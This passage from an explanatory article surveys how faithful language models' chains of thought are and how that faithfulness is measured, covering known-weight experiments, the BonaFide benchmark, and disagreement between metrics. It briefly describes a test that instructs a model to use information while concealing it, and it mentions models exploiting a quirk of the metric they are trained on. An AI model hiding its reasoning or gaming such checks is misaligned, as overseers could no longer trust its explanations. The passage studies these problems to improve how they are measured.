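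Next, the researchers trained the models to report the weights of half the characters and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation it accounts for, so GPT-4o's reports now accounted for about 55% of the variation in its weights, up from about 29%.

This design is useful for testing explanations because the weights are random, so a plausible guess doesn't help. A loan model trained this way might favour applicants with short employment histories, and an explanation based on normal lending practice would then be wrong. Plunkett and colleagues used the design to assess models' reports, but researchers could also use it to assess faithfulness metrics, by checking whether the metrics give higher scores to more accurate reports.

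The known weights still only summarize the models' choices. They show how much each attribute mattered, but not how the models combined the attributes. Parcalabescu and Frank could fairly object that accurate reports show only that two kinds of output agree. Plunkett and colleagues leave open whether the models examined their own workings. The same training examples could have taught a model both to choose like Macbeth and to describe Macbeth's tastes.

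### When the output gives the reasoning away

In *Faithfulness Metrics Don't Measure Faithfulness*, Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva (2026) design tasks in which the output shows which intermediate calculations must have produced it, without editing the model. Suppose a bank's formula gives a risk score of 41 if the model uses the applicant's income before tax and 43 if it uses her income after tax. A score of 41 then shows that the model used her income before tax, even if its chain of thought describes using her income after tax.

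The BonaFide benchmark contains 3,066 labelled chains of thought from 10 models on 13 tasks. Most metrics performed close to chance, and they did worse on longer chains. The best metric for whole chains had an AUROC of 0.70, meaning that it scores a random faithful chain higher than a random unfaithful one 70% of the time. A different metric was best at judging single steps, with an AUROC of 0.59. Neither metric did well at both tasks, and both needed a prohibitive amount of computation.

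This is the strongest evidence so far against relying on any one metric, because the labels don't depend on an edit having worked. But the labels are valid only if no other calculation could have given the same output. This limits the method to specially designed tasks, since too many lines of reasoning could lead to a plain approval or rejection.

An AUROC of 0.70 on BonaFide can't be compared directly with a diagnosticity of 0.70. Each of Zaman and Srivastava's pairs contains two explanations of the same answer from the same model, while AUROC also compares chains written for different questions. A metric that gives higher scores to every explanation of an easy question could therefore do well on their pairs and badly on BonaFide.

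*FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) uses labels verified by experts, which lets it cover ordinary tasks. But this approach is open to Jacovi and Goldberg's objection that people can't recognise a faithful explanation by reading it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues similarly criticise earlier benchmarks for relying on substitutes for faithfulness, such as plausibility. An expert can notice when a chain of thought contradicts the model's answer, but can't tell by reading a sensible chain whether it played any part in producing the answer.

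*Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) checks its own metric by giving a model extra information and telling it to use the information without acknowledging it. The metric should then report less faithful reasoning, but how much less is unknown because the model may ignore the information. The instruction to keep a secret could also change the reasoning in other ways, so the test needs a control in which the model is told to conceal something useless.

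### What disagreement between metrics means

If all faithfulness metrics measured the same thing, training a model to do better on one should improve its scores on the others. Sun uses the FaithMATE framework to examine how reliable existing chain-of-thought metrics are, and studies how faithfulness measured through the text and faithfulness measured through the model's parameters affect each other during training. If gains on one metric didn't carry over to another, the two might measure different aspects of faithfulness, or the model might have learned to exploit a quirk of the metric it was trained on. That result alone wouldn't show which explanation was right.

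Two tests can give different results without contradicting each other. If the loan model's chain of thought determines its decision but leaves out the branch manager's note, it would pass a test that adds mistakes to the reasoning and fail a hint test, and both results would be correct. Averaging them would hide the omission. Two metrics conflict only if they are meant to measure the same property of the same explanation. In that case at least one must be wrong, but the conflict alone doesn't show which.

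Agreement between tests can also mislead. Cutting GPT-2's reasoning short and replacing it with dots both gave a score of 0%, but the two results were hardly independent, because both tests rely on the answer changing. In their paper on planted hints, Zaman and Srivastava recommend using several kinds of metric together. This helps most when the metrics have different weaknesses.

Before choosing a test, a bank could train a copy of its loan model to weigh income, employment and postcode in known proportions. It could then write some explanations that report these weights accurately and others that leave out the postcode. If a test can't distinguish the two kinds, the bank has little reason to trust the test's results for the original model. A test that succeeds on the copy might still fail on the original, which may not weigh applicants' details in fixed proportions.
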